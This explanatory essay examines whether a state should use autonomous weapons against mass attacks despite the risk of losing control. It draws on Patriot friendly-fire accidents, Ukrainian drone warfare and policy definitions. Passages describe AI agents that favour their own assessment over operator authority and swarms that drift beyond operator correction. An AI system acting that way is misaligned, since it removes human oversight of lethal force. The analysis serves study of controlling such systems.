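# Using a powerful autonomous weapon against a large threat when control of it may be lost

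## What an autonomous weapon is and what losing control of it means

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing or approving each one. Some need no advanced AI, such as a drone that searches for radar signals and dives into their source. Newer ones use image recognition to find vehicles or fuel tanks. An autonomous weapon can also be a program that selects and attacks targets inside computer networks. Armed forces want these weapons because they react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams the radio, but those same qualities make them hard to supervise. A state under heavy attack may therefore find that its most powerful weapon is one it cannot fully predict or reliably call back. It must then decide whether to use the weapon freely, within limits, or not at all.

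### The definition and the place of the operator

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, gives the most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon system. It is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The classification depends on who picks the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A weapon that an operator could override is still autonomous if it can pick and attack targets without being told to. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or the specific group that an operator has selected, and a specific group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not every tank of a given model.

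International forums have no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress. The Red Cross uses wording close to the American definition, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, and adds the consequence that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. The same article reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed in September 2026 on a text describing such weapons, which was still unpublished a month later. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, would extend the term to software that assigns targets to other weapons, arguing that the decision to kill is moving to such software.

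Specialists usually sort weapons by where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target.

With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each attack. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, gives the example of the American HARM, a missile that guides itself to radar transmitters after launch. The missile flies for only about four and a half minutes, so a crew has to fire it at a radar whose position they already know or strongly suspect. Each launch is therefore a human decision about one target.

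With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx gun on US warships, which in automatic mode detects incoming missiles and fires on them while the crew watches.

With a human *out* of the loop, nobody can do either in time. Israel's Harpy hunts radars, as the HARM does, but it stays in the air for more than two and a half hours and searches a wide area. Its operators know roughly where radars are likely to be but not which one it will hit, and they may have no way to recall it.

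A weapon's place on this list depends on how people choose to use it as well as how it is built. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed them with an operator on the loop, and they can reportedly run a whole mission alone. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to approve each attack. Human control can also be loosened. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes an expected move from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

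### Control without live supervision

Scharre divides control of an unsupervised system into two abilities. The operators must be able to predict what the system will do where they send it, including the conditions under which it will fail, so that they can avoid them. They must also be able to correct the system when it departs from what they intended. Someone who sets a thermostat and leaves the house relies on the first ability alone, and learns whether the prediction was right after coming home.

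Up to a point, being able to predict what a weapon will do can make up for being unable to stop it, and vice versa. A Harpy that nobody can recall is still under fair control if its operators are certain that the only radars within its reach belong to the enemy. A weapon whose behavior is hard to predict may be tolerable if someone can stop it at once. The danger becomes serious when both abilities decline together, which tends to happen as weapons become more capable.

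A complex machine's behavior is harder to predict because people give it tasks in which they cannot foresee every situation it will meet. No engineer, for example, can list in advance every moment when a self-driving car in a crowded city should brake. Scharre notes that complex systems are not erratic and may well behave safely almost all the time, but their operators no longer know where the safe conditions end.

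Speed is the main obstacle to a human correcting an autonomous weapon. Scharre gives the example of a car's steering wheel, which is a real safeguard for an alert driver in a slow car but offers only the illusion of control to an inattentive passenger at highway speed in dense traffic. Similarly, a human "on the loop", who supervises a very fast weapon and can in principle intervene, may be unable to do so in time.

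Risk, in this account, combines the probability that the system departs from its operators' intentions in a given environment with the damage it could do before they correct it or it stops by itself (its damage potential). Both are needed to judge the risk. For example, a hypothetical weapon that goes wrong on one mission in 100 and kills one person each time has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths per mission. Another that goes wrong on only one mission in 10,000 but kills 1,000 people each time has an expected toll of 0.1, which is ten times higher even though it fails a hundred times less often.

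### Three kinds of loss, and whether one definition covers them

A malfunction can make a weapon behave in ways its operators did not intend. Scharre recounts that when eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

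An enemy can also cause loss of control by hacking the weapon and taking it over, or by deceiving it. To deceive it, the enemy may feed it false signals (spoofing) or provoke a reaction that the enemy has learned to expect.

A weapon can also function properly, with no enemy interfering, and still pursue its task in a way nobody wanted. AI researchers call this misalignment. *The Controllability Trap*, a 2026 paper on military AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves), describes two ways this can happen. An agent may interpret a plain-language order differently from the officer who gave it. It may also give its own assessment of the evidence more weight than the operator's authority, when the operator has no time to check its reasoning.

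Sources group these causes differently. The Department of Defense includes coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and cyberattacks in one definition of failure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats malfunction as the necessary trigger for any loss of control, divides it into misalignment and "pure malfunction", and regards hostile inputs as a possible source of both. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for AI systems pursuing objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override, which would leave out a jammed sensor. These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. For example, better security against intruders does not correct a badly specified task.

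The most ambitious attempt at a single definition of control is in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes most writing on the subject for never defining the term. The paper says someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to cope with whatever the surroundings produce; and subordinate parts whose own goals agree well enough with those of whoever is in control.

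All three kinds of loss fit. A malfunction breaks the cycle at one of its steps, and so does spoofing, which corrupts the sensing. Misalignment and hijacking are both failures of the fourth condition. The paper's civilian example of a delivery driver who steals the truck illustrates hijacking, because the employer is no longer in control even though the driver fully is.

The definition is too wide for describing a weapon that has gone wrong. Chin and colleagues count it as a loss of control when a missile defence that can stop any one missile faces 1,000 at once, because its capacity has run out. Yet every interceptor in that battle may have done exactly what its crew wanted. By the same logic, a state that never uses its weapon and loses the war has also lost control, which is a useful reminder that holding back does not always preserve control. Chin and colleagues do insist that one must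 always ask who is in control, and at what level.

A narrower definition works better. Operators have lost control of a weapon when it no longer behaves as they intend and they cannot correct it before it does harm. This still covers malfunction, enemy interference and misalignment, but excludes the overwhelmed missile defence. The second condition makes the definition stricter than Scharre's usage, which counts any departure from intention as a loss of effective control. If a drone locks on to a bus and its operator aborts the attack in time, the operator has kept control despite the drone's failure.

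The weak point of the definition is the word "intend". On July 6, 2026, a drone with no radio link flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, the Hindustan Times reports, citing a New York Times investigation. Russian operators had sent it towards a petrol station without designating a target, and its software most likely picked out propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. It missed and exploded against an apartment building, killing three people. If the operators wanted to hit the tanks, the strike meets the definition, because it was an unintended engagement, an attack on people they did not mean to hit, and nobody could have called it off. But a stray artillery shell would also meet the definition. An autonomous weapon differs from a shell because it can choose the wrong target as well as miss the right one, and at Zaporizhzhia the software may have chosen the target the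 operators wanted.

Sometimes the operators have no intention for the weapon to depart from, because they never considered the situation it meets. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation and may never have thought about whether the swarm should hunt the tanks one by one. Operators will be in this position more often as weapons get better at improvising.

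### Four weapons compared

These weapons differ greatly in power and in how controllable they are. The ranking below, from most to least controllable, is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Weapon | Power | Can operators predict it? | Can they correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ship or missile defence | Great, but only close to what it protects | Mostly: one narrow task | Yes, if they notice the error within seconds |
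| Drone that finds its own target | One warhead, wide search area | They know the type of target, not which one | Not without a radio link |
| Large drone swarm | Many warheads at once | Less, since the drones react to each other | Perhaps as a group, while the links hold |
| Self-spreading cyberweapon | Potentially every vulnerable machine it reaches | Poorly: nobody has a full map of its path | Hardly, once copies are out |

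The second row is changing fastest. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, as able to find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS applies a stricter standard, which includes planning a route and choosing how to strike, and finds that no one has yet fielded a drone that meets it, though the V2U comes closest.

A swarm is a group of such drones that respond to one another. *The Controllability Trap* describes a way this can fail. One compromised unit behaves oddly, its neighbours take defensive measures that make them harder to correct, and those measures then look odd to the units around them. Each reaction is reasonable, but together they cut the operator off from the whole group.

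Even so, a swarm eventually runs out of ammunition. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) points out that physical weapons in general stop doing damage without fuel, ammunition and maintenance. A program that copies itself from machine to machine has no such limit, since it runs on its victims' computers and electricity. It is the least controllable of the four weapons, but Directive 3000.09, the best-known policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover it because the directive excludes cyber capabilities.

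A more powerful weapon can be easier to control than a weaker one. For example, a swarm that waits for approval before every attack is easier to control than a single drone with no antenna to receive commands. Operators have less control when a weapon has more freedom over where and when it acts and which targets it chooses, but they can partly limit that freedom.

### The three options

A state that holds such a weapon can therefore do one of three things. *Full use* means deploying it with all the autonomy it is capable of. *Bounded use* means deploying it within set limits on area, time, target type, number or supervision, as Anduril's customers reportedly did when they kept a human approval step in a drone that could operate without one. *Restraint* means not deploying it, and either countering the threat by other means or enduring it.

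Holding back an autonomous weapon also carries risk, because the other means kill by mistake too. Soldiers fire on their own side and on civilians, and Scharre adds that people sometimes commit atrocities on purpose. Scharre therefore compares an autonomous weapon with an equivalent one that has a person in the loop, not with a perfect one. The Department of Defense similarly says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not "never engaging targets". This view is unsurprising from a department that buys weapons. But the logic holds, because a warship that never fires to avoid hitting an airliner will not stop a missile.

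Scharre thinks an autonomous weapon might fail less often than people do and still be more dangerous, because thousands of identical weapons could all make the same mistake at the same moment, which thousands of soldiers will not do.

The right alternative to compare an autonomous weapon with depends on the threat. A weapon with a person in the loop can usually deal with a few slow targets, so choosing an autonomous one requires evidence that it does better. No crew could approve each shot against a hundred missiles due to arrive within a minute, so in that case the comparison is between the machine's mistakes and the missiles that would otherwise get through.

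## What an autonomous weapon gains against a large threat

Armed forces have five main reasons for letting a weapon pick its own targets. It can react faster than a crew, fight in greater numbers than pilots can steer, keep going when the enemy jams its radio, spare soldiers from danger, and aim more steadily than a tired person. Leaving aside deterrence, some of these gains are large and others are very small compared with the best weapon that keeps a person in or on the loop.

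### Speed against a mass attack

Suppose 100 attack drones reach a military base within 60 seconds, and an operator needs 10 seconds to check each one and approve a shot at it. One operator can handle 6 drones in that minute, so four can handle 24, and the other 76 arrive without anyone having fired at them. The base would need 17 operators to handle all 100.

Automatic fire removes this queue, but it doesn't improve the base's sensors, enlarge its stock of interceptors (the magazine) or raise the share of shots that hit. If the sensors detect 90 of the 100 drones, the base has 80 interceptors, and 70% of interceptors hit, the four operators bring down about 17 drones and automatic fire brings down 56. The other 44 would get through even with faster software, because the sensors miss 10, the base has no interceptor left for another 10, and 24 interceptors miss.

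The base could get most of this gain with a person still in charge. If the drones fly in clusters of five and an operator approves shots at a whole cluster at once, four operators can cover up to 120 drones in the minute, which is more than the base has interceptors for. This would still count as semi-autonomous under the American definition, since a person has selected the specific group. A supervised automatic mode like the Phalanx gun's also brings down 56, and its crew can switch it off. Automatic fire has a big advantage over a weapon that needs approval for each shot, but removing the supervisor too adds nothing in this example.

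Someone who looks at five dots on a screen for ten seconds may not really be deciding anything. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the faster machine. If Hoskins is right, human approval protects a state less than it thinks, so the state gives up less by dropping it.

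Real warning times can be even shorter than in the example. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a technical paper on drone detection, reports that an operator can have as little as 3 to 8 seconds to respond when a small drone approaches at 30 metres per second and the alarm sounds only after it enters the protected airspace. A 10-second approval is then too slow even for a single drone.

Earlier detection also gains time. Ukraine's Zvook network of microphones can identify drones up to 4.8 kilometres away and report them within 12 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A drone flying at 30 metres per second takes 160 seconds to cover that distance, so operators at the imaginary base would have up to 148 seconds before the first drone arrived, plus the 60 seconds in which the rest came in. In that time four operators could approve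 80 shots, one for every interceptor they have. This assumes that the microphones work at their best range and that the attacking drones are slow.

The total size of a raid matters less than how many weapons reach one place together. In the largest Russian attack of 2026 up to mid-April, Ukrainian defences stopped 636 drones and 31 missiles, while 20 drones and 12 missiles got through and 17 people died, according to Info.sk's *Fedorov ohlásil revolúciu vo vojne* (2026). Ukraine stopped about 97% of the drones, and its defence ministry's rules require a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception. Faster drones are harder to stop. In late September, Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026) reported that rate for Russia's jet-powered models. Automatic fire would help with the shorter time a jet drone leaves for approval, but it would not make the drone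 easier to catch and hit.

### More weapons than pilots

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person view) quadcopter, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Each drone usually needs its own pilot. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026) cites data from Ukrainian special operators showing that knocking out a heavily protected armoured vehicle takes 10 to 15 such drones on average.

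The paper also gives the example of a campaign in which a brigade must disable 450 armoured vehicles belonging to an equally capable enemy. A cautious planner would allow for a success rate as low as 14%, which means preparing for about 3,200 drone attacks. The drones would be cheap, at a little over €3 million in total, but enough experienced pilots may be harder to find than the money.

Partial automation already eases this shortage. Soldiers can learn to use drones with self-guiding features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. One crew can also manage many weapons. The Ukrainian company Aero Center is developing an air defence system, ALITA, in which two people would run 64 interceptor drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*. The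 interceptors would take off by themselves and fly at up to 450 kilometres an hour, but an operator would give the final command to strike. RBC-Ukraine reports that the system would cut the number of people needed by 70–80%.

ALITA would therefore bring much of the gain in numbers while keeping human approval, but it would be limited in a mass attack. At 10 seconds per command, two operators can order 12 strikes in a minute, leaving the other 52 interceptors in the air without permission to strike. Full autonomy adds a lot if all 64 have to strike at once and very little if the targets come one after another. These are design figures, however, and CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukrainian work on true swarms, whose members coordinate among themselves, had not gone beyond small experiments.

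### Working through jamming

A jammer overwhelms a drone's radio link with noise. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, according to CSIS, and each one protects a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. An ordinary FPV drone therefore tends to lose contact with its pilot in the last seconds of the attack, when steering matters most. Hills, buildings and friendly jammers can also block the signal.

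The usual remedy is terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone towards the target, picks it out on the video and locks on. Software on the drone then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the rest of the way. With TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that costs less than $100, the pilot can lock on from up to 1,000 metres away, according to DroneXL (2026), and the drone completes the strike even if it loses contact. A jammer with a radius of 300 metres then acts too late, because the pilot has locked on before the drone comes within its range.

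*The New York Times Magazine* described one such strike in a report that the AI Incident Database has archived. At Borysivka, after drones flown by hand had missed a building that Russian soldiers were using, a drone called Bumblebee lost its signal while diving at it but carried on and hit the wall. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes another pilot, who told Reuters about a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank. Without the extra guidance, the pilot said, "we simply could not hit it".

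The best-known figures on hit rates come from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of which sell the guidance equipment. CSIS found that onboard guidance raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. The gain is smaller over highly skilled pilots, whose success rate the same study puts at 30–50%. Guidance makes success 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely as it is for them, which is still a large improvement.

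TFL-1 hit its target in all of its first 10 trial launches, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, but the 412th Nemesis Brigade reported about 50% success in its first 20 uses in battle. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. The trade site Defence Matters noted that no outside party had verified the headline figures and that the companies had published nothing on how often the module locks on to the wrong object. DroneXL reports that the claim of over 70% direct hits for the Bumblebee comes from a sales pamphlet.

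| How the drone reaches its target | Success rate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand, typical | 10–20% | Interviews by CSIS |
| Flown by hand, range across units | 20–50% | Ukrainian sources in *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* |
| Flown by hand, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | Interviews by CSIS |
| Terminal guidance, several makes | 70–80% | Interviews by CSIS |
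| TFL-1 guidance, trials | 10 out of 10 | Early tests, in UAS Vision |
| TFL-1 guidance, combat | About 50% of 20 | One brigade, in UAS Vision |
| Bumblebee guidance | Over 70% | Sales pamphlet, in DroneXL |

Official statistics do not settle the matter. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than a million verified targets hit between January and mid-July 2026, with the monthly number rising from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. But the ministry counts hits rather than launches, and it awarded twice as much money in drone contracts as in the same months of 2025, so Ukraine may simply have been flying more drones.

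A person chose the target in every row of the table, so none of these drones is an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The figures mainly show how well weapons now work with a person in the loop, which is weak evidence for removing that person.

The extra gain from full autonomy begins when the operator loses the link before finding the target. Ukraine's defence ministry describes something close to this in Ukrinform's *ШІ проти ворожого тилу*, on strikes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. More than 50 kilometres in, Russian forces often block or falsify satellite navigation, so the drone finds its position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. When the drone nears its assigned square, the software takes over, looks for shapes it has learned, such as a missile launcher or a radar, and dives at one. The ministry does not give a hit rate. People have chosen the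 place and the type of target, but the software may pick out the particular launcher.

When jamming prevents direct control, the alternative to an autonomous weapon may be no strike at all, so the gain is large. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets in these conditions. Some other drones trail a fibre-optic cable that jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can see and steer until impact, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. A commander who can reach the target with a cable, or lock on before the link fails, gains little by letting the drone choose.

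### The ten-drone account

The best-known report of a fully autonomous attack on soldiers depends on the word of one man, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. In June 2026 *New Scientist* published his account of a combat test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres to the front in about 10 minutes, according to RBC-Ukraine. They then switched to "Terminator" mode, in which they were to search a set area and attack any enemy they found.

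The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. Pilots later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence that such a weapon has killed soldiers, according to UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian state. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, and that attacks of this kind leave few operator logs or video feeds to check. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the subject because he heads Aero Center, the company behind ALITA, which had no part in the test.

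Even if every detail is true, the test is weak evidence of military value. Ten drones apparently hit about three targets, which a good pilot might manage by hand. Kokhanovskyy called it a one-off, and RBC-Ukraine reports that such tests remain exceptional because they risk hitting friendly troops or civilians and require very complex planning. Ten drones are also too few to establish that keeping humans in the loop works better, although Tom's Hardware reports that one academic quoted by *New Scientist* concluded the attack must have shown this. The drones did reach and attack targets in complete radio silence, which an ordinary FPV drone cannot do.

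### Sparing soldiers and steadying the aim

CSIS found that the Ukrainian armed forces' central aim in developing new technology is to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has far more people to lose. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian losses, and that the Russians there had surrendered. Ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of the year.

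Distance protects the soldiers, however, and a weapon that chose its own targets would not make operators who are already far away any safer. The Decoder, which reported Zelensky's announcement, pointed out that unmanned weapons are not necessarily autonomous, and that people steered the ground robots by remote control in a similar operation near Lyptsi in December 2024. Ukraine also says it has shot down targets with interceptor drones whose operators were hundreds or even thousands of kilometres away, according to Info.sk.

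Autonomy would help FPV crews more. They typically work 10 to 15 kilometres behind the front, where the enemy can find and attack them. A drone that needs no radio link after launch gives them less reason to stay there, and a force that needs fewer pilots exposes fewer people. This gain is small compared with the gain from replacing infantry with remotely controlled machines.

Onboard software also steers a weapon better than a remote pilot does. CSIS found that a pilot may be exhausted or frightened and that the video can arrive two or three seconds late, in which time a truck moving at 80 kilometres an hour covers 44 to 67 metres. The software tracks the truck without that delay and never tires. Once it has locked on, it steers equally well whether a person or a computer picked the truck, so letting the weapon choose its target doesn't improve its aim.

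Current guidance software will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, a pilot who still has a signal can improve the aim by nudging the drone towards thinner armour during the final dive.

### Whether civilians would be safer

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of a humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons. He argues that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain of its target, whereas a soldier in danger may shoot before being sure. A robot also feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. Arkin thinks such machines could one day follow the laws of war better than people do, though he does not expect them to be perfect.

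Jevglevskaja and Liivoja make a more cautious case in *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*. They complain that the group of government experts discussing these weapons under the UN's conventional weapons treaty has described the risks in detail but barely mentioned possible benefits, such as greater accuracy in some situations or weapons that destroy themselves automatically. They don't want anyone to ignore the risks, but they think the benefits might sometimes be so great that using an autonomous weapon would be legally or ethically obligatory.

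The evidence for this comes mostly from weapons with limited tasks. According to The Cipher Brief, Israel's Iron Dome calculates where incoming rockets are heading and intercepts them so that the debris falls in the least populated areas. A crew could hardly calculate this in time, so automation probably does save civilians here. But this is little evidence that a drone looking for soldiers in a town would also save civilians. Supporting Arkin's claim would require comparing how many civilians autonomous and human-directed weapons harm in similar attacks, and there is no good battlefield comparison of this kind.

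Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, replied in The Cipher Brief that even if such weapons reduced casualties, governments might then go to war more readily, and the total harm could rise. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja themselves give a reason for caution when they recall that people once defended chemical weapons as more humane than the alternatives, because these weapons killed and permanently injured a relatively low share of their victims.

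A stronger objection is that remote control already removes much of the danger Arkin has in mind. A drone pilot several kilometres away will not be killed if the person on the screen turns out to be armed, so the pilot can wait. Pilots can be angry or careless, so software might still have some advantage. But pilots can also notice things that nobody trained the software to look for, including an attempt to surrender.

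The benefit also depends on what people tell the weapon to do. A machine that could hold its fire when in doubt will not do so if its operators have set it to attack everything in an area. Kokhanovskyy described the ten drones in those terms: "Everything it sees will be killed." The Zaporizhzhia strike does not support the humanitarian case either.

### How enemies reduce the gains

None of these advantages is permanent. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* estimates that an FPV drone has a 50% chance of disabling an armoured vehicle that has no special protection. Against a capable enemy with jammers, guns and added armour, the chance drops to 19%, and for a more expensive military attack drone it drops from about 80% to 47%. The inputs are the paper's informed estimates, not measurements. Terminal guidance helps against jammers, but metal screens and soldiers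 with shotguns work just as well against a drone that steers itself.

Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that an enemy can also use camouflage, decoys and electronic deception to distort what an AI system perceives. Ukraine's defence ministry says modern software can tell a real vehicle from a dummy by its shape, its surface and the heat of its engine, but it has not said how often the software gets this right. An enemy can imitate engine heat by putting a heater in the dummy. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining their software on new footage as the tricks change.

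An autonomous weapon's advantage under jamming may shrink if ordinary weapons become more resistant to it. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit better satellite equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026). These bombs fly to coordinates that people have given them, so the more reliably they arrive, the weaker the case for a weapon that finds its own target, at least when the target stays still.

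Saturation is harder to overcome, because an attacker can respond to automatic fire by sending more drones. In the earlier example, if the attacker sent 200 drones instead of 100, the defender would still have only 80 interceptors. Automatic fire would still bring down 56 drones, and the other 144 would get through. The defender would be far better off than with four operators approving each shot, but could stop more drones only with more interceptors or a higher hit rate.

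A state that saves its autonomous weapon for an emergency may surprise the enemy, which has had no chance to study it. But the state's engineers will not have been able to improve the weapon's software using experience against that enemy. The high success rates from Ukraine come from a war where engineers could see what had failed and send out corrections, so a state using its weapon for the first time should not count on matching those rates.

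## How control is lost

A weapon can attack the wrong target because it meets conditions its designers did not foresee or because its sensors misread something. Its operators may trust it too much or misunderstand what it is set to do. An enemy may deceive or hack it, or a communications link may fail. Most serious accidents involve several of these at once. The best-documented examples come from the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

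### Rules written for another war

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

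Safeguard's rules made sense in a nuclear war, when almost any risk of a mistaken shot would have been acceptable. But the Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and the computer is more likely to misclassify something. Hawley calls the Patriot's rules "brittle" because they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

An autonomous weapon can make a wrongful attack without malfunctioning. Designers write rules for the objects they expect, but the armed forces use the weapon somewhere with different objects, and one of those fits the description of a target. This is the usual way that unforeseen conditions lead to a wrongful attack.

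Unforeseen use can also stop a weapon from working when people need it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of military software accidents, describes how a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The longer the Patriot's computer ran, the less precisely it tracked missiles. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

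### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading straight for them. The battery sent the object an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

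The British inquiry found many contributing causes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and was so broad that a descending Tornado matched it. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the aircrew did not know. The battery could not query the aircraft with the simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. If the Tornado's IFF had lost power, though, it might not have answered that query either.

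Poor communications also contributed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also suspected that the poor connection partly explained the missing codes, so two safeguards that looked separate may have failed for the same reason.

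If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This suggests the rules were unsafe, since a crew could follow them and still kill two allies.

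### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look at any target before firing again. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Around this time, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, killing no one.

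On April 2 Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his main concerns. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, they could interfere with one another and produce a false track of a ballistic missile. One such track appeared during White's return flight.

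Hawley reports that the officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The officer only wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been, its own seeker searched for a target and found White's aircraft, and White was killed.

Engineers call this mode confusion, in which a person gives a command that would be harmless in one mode while the machine is in another. Commanders had introduced the standby arrangement as a precaution, but it made the confusion possible because an order to get ready now had the effect of an order to fire.

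US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, and because each report seemed to confirm the others, the operators became "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, so in this account White was killed by a deliberate decision rather than a misunderstood switch.

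Hawley's version better explains why batteries with an added safeguard fired anyway, and he led the Army's later work on Patriot operators' alertness. But he had been warning against the automatic mode since 1992, so the accident supported his case. Even if Central Command's version is right, the second battery's report was poor confirmation if the same interference had fooled both radars.

### Why the crews believed the machine

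People who work with a machine that is usually right tend to accept its output without checking, even when there are signs that it is wrong. Hawley describes how this tendency, called automation bias, can develop over years. The Patriot appeared to do well in 1991, so the Army came to trust its automatic mode, then reduced crew training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. Crews learned drills by rote and had little practice with ambiguous cases.

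Long quiet periods make operators slow to notice the rare error. An American general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Once operators notice an error, they must work out what is happening before they can intervene sensibly, and by then it may be too late. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automatic one.

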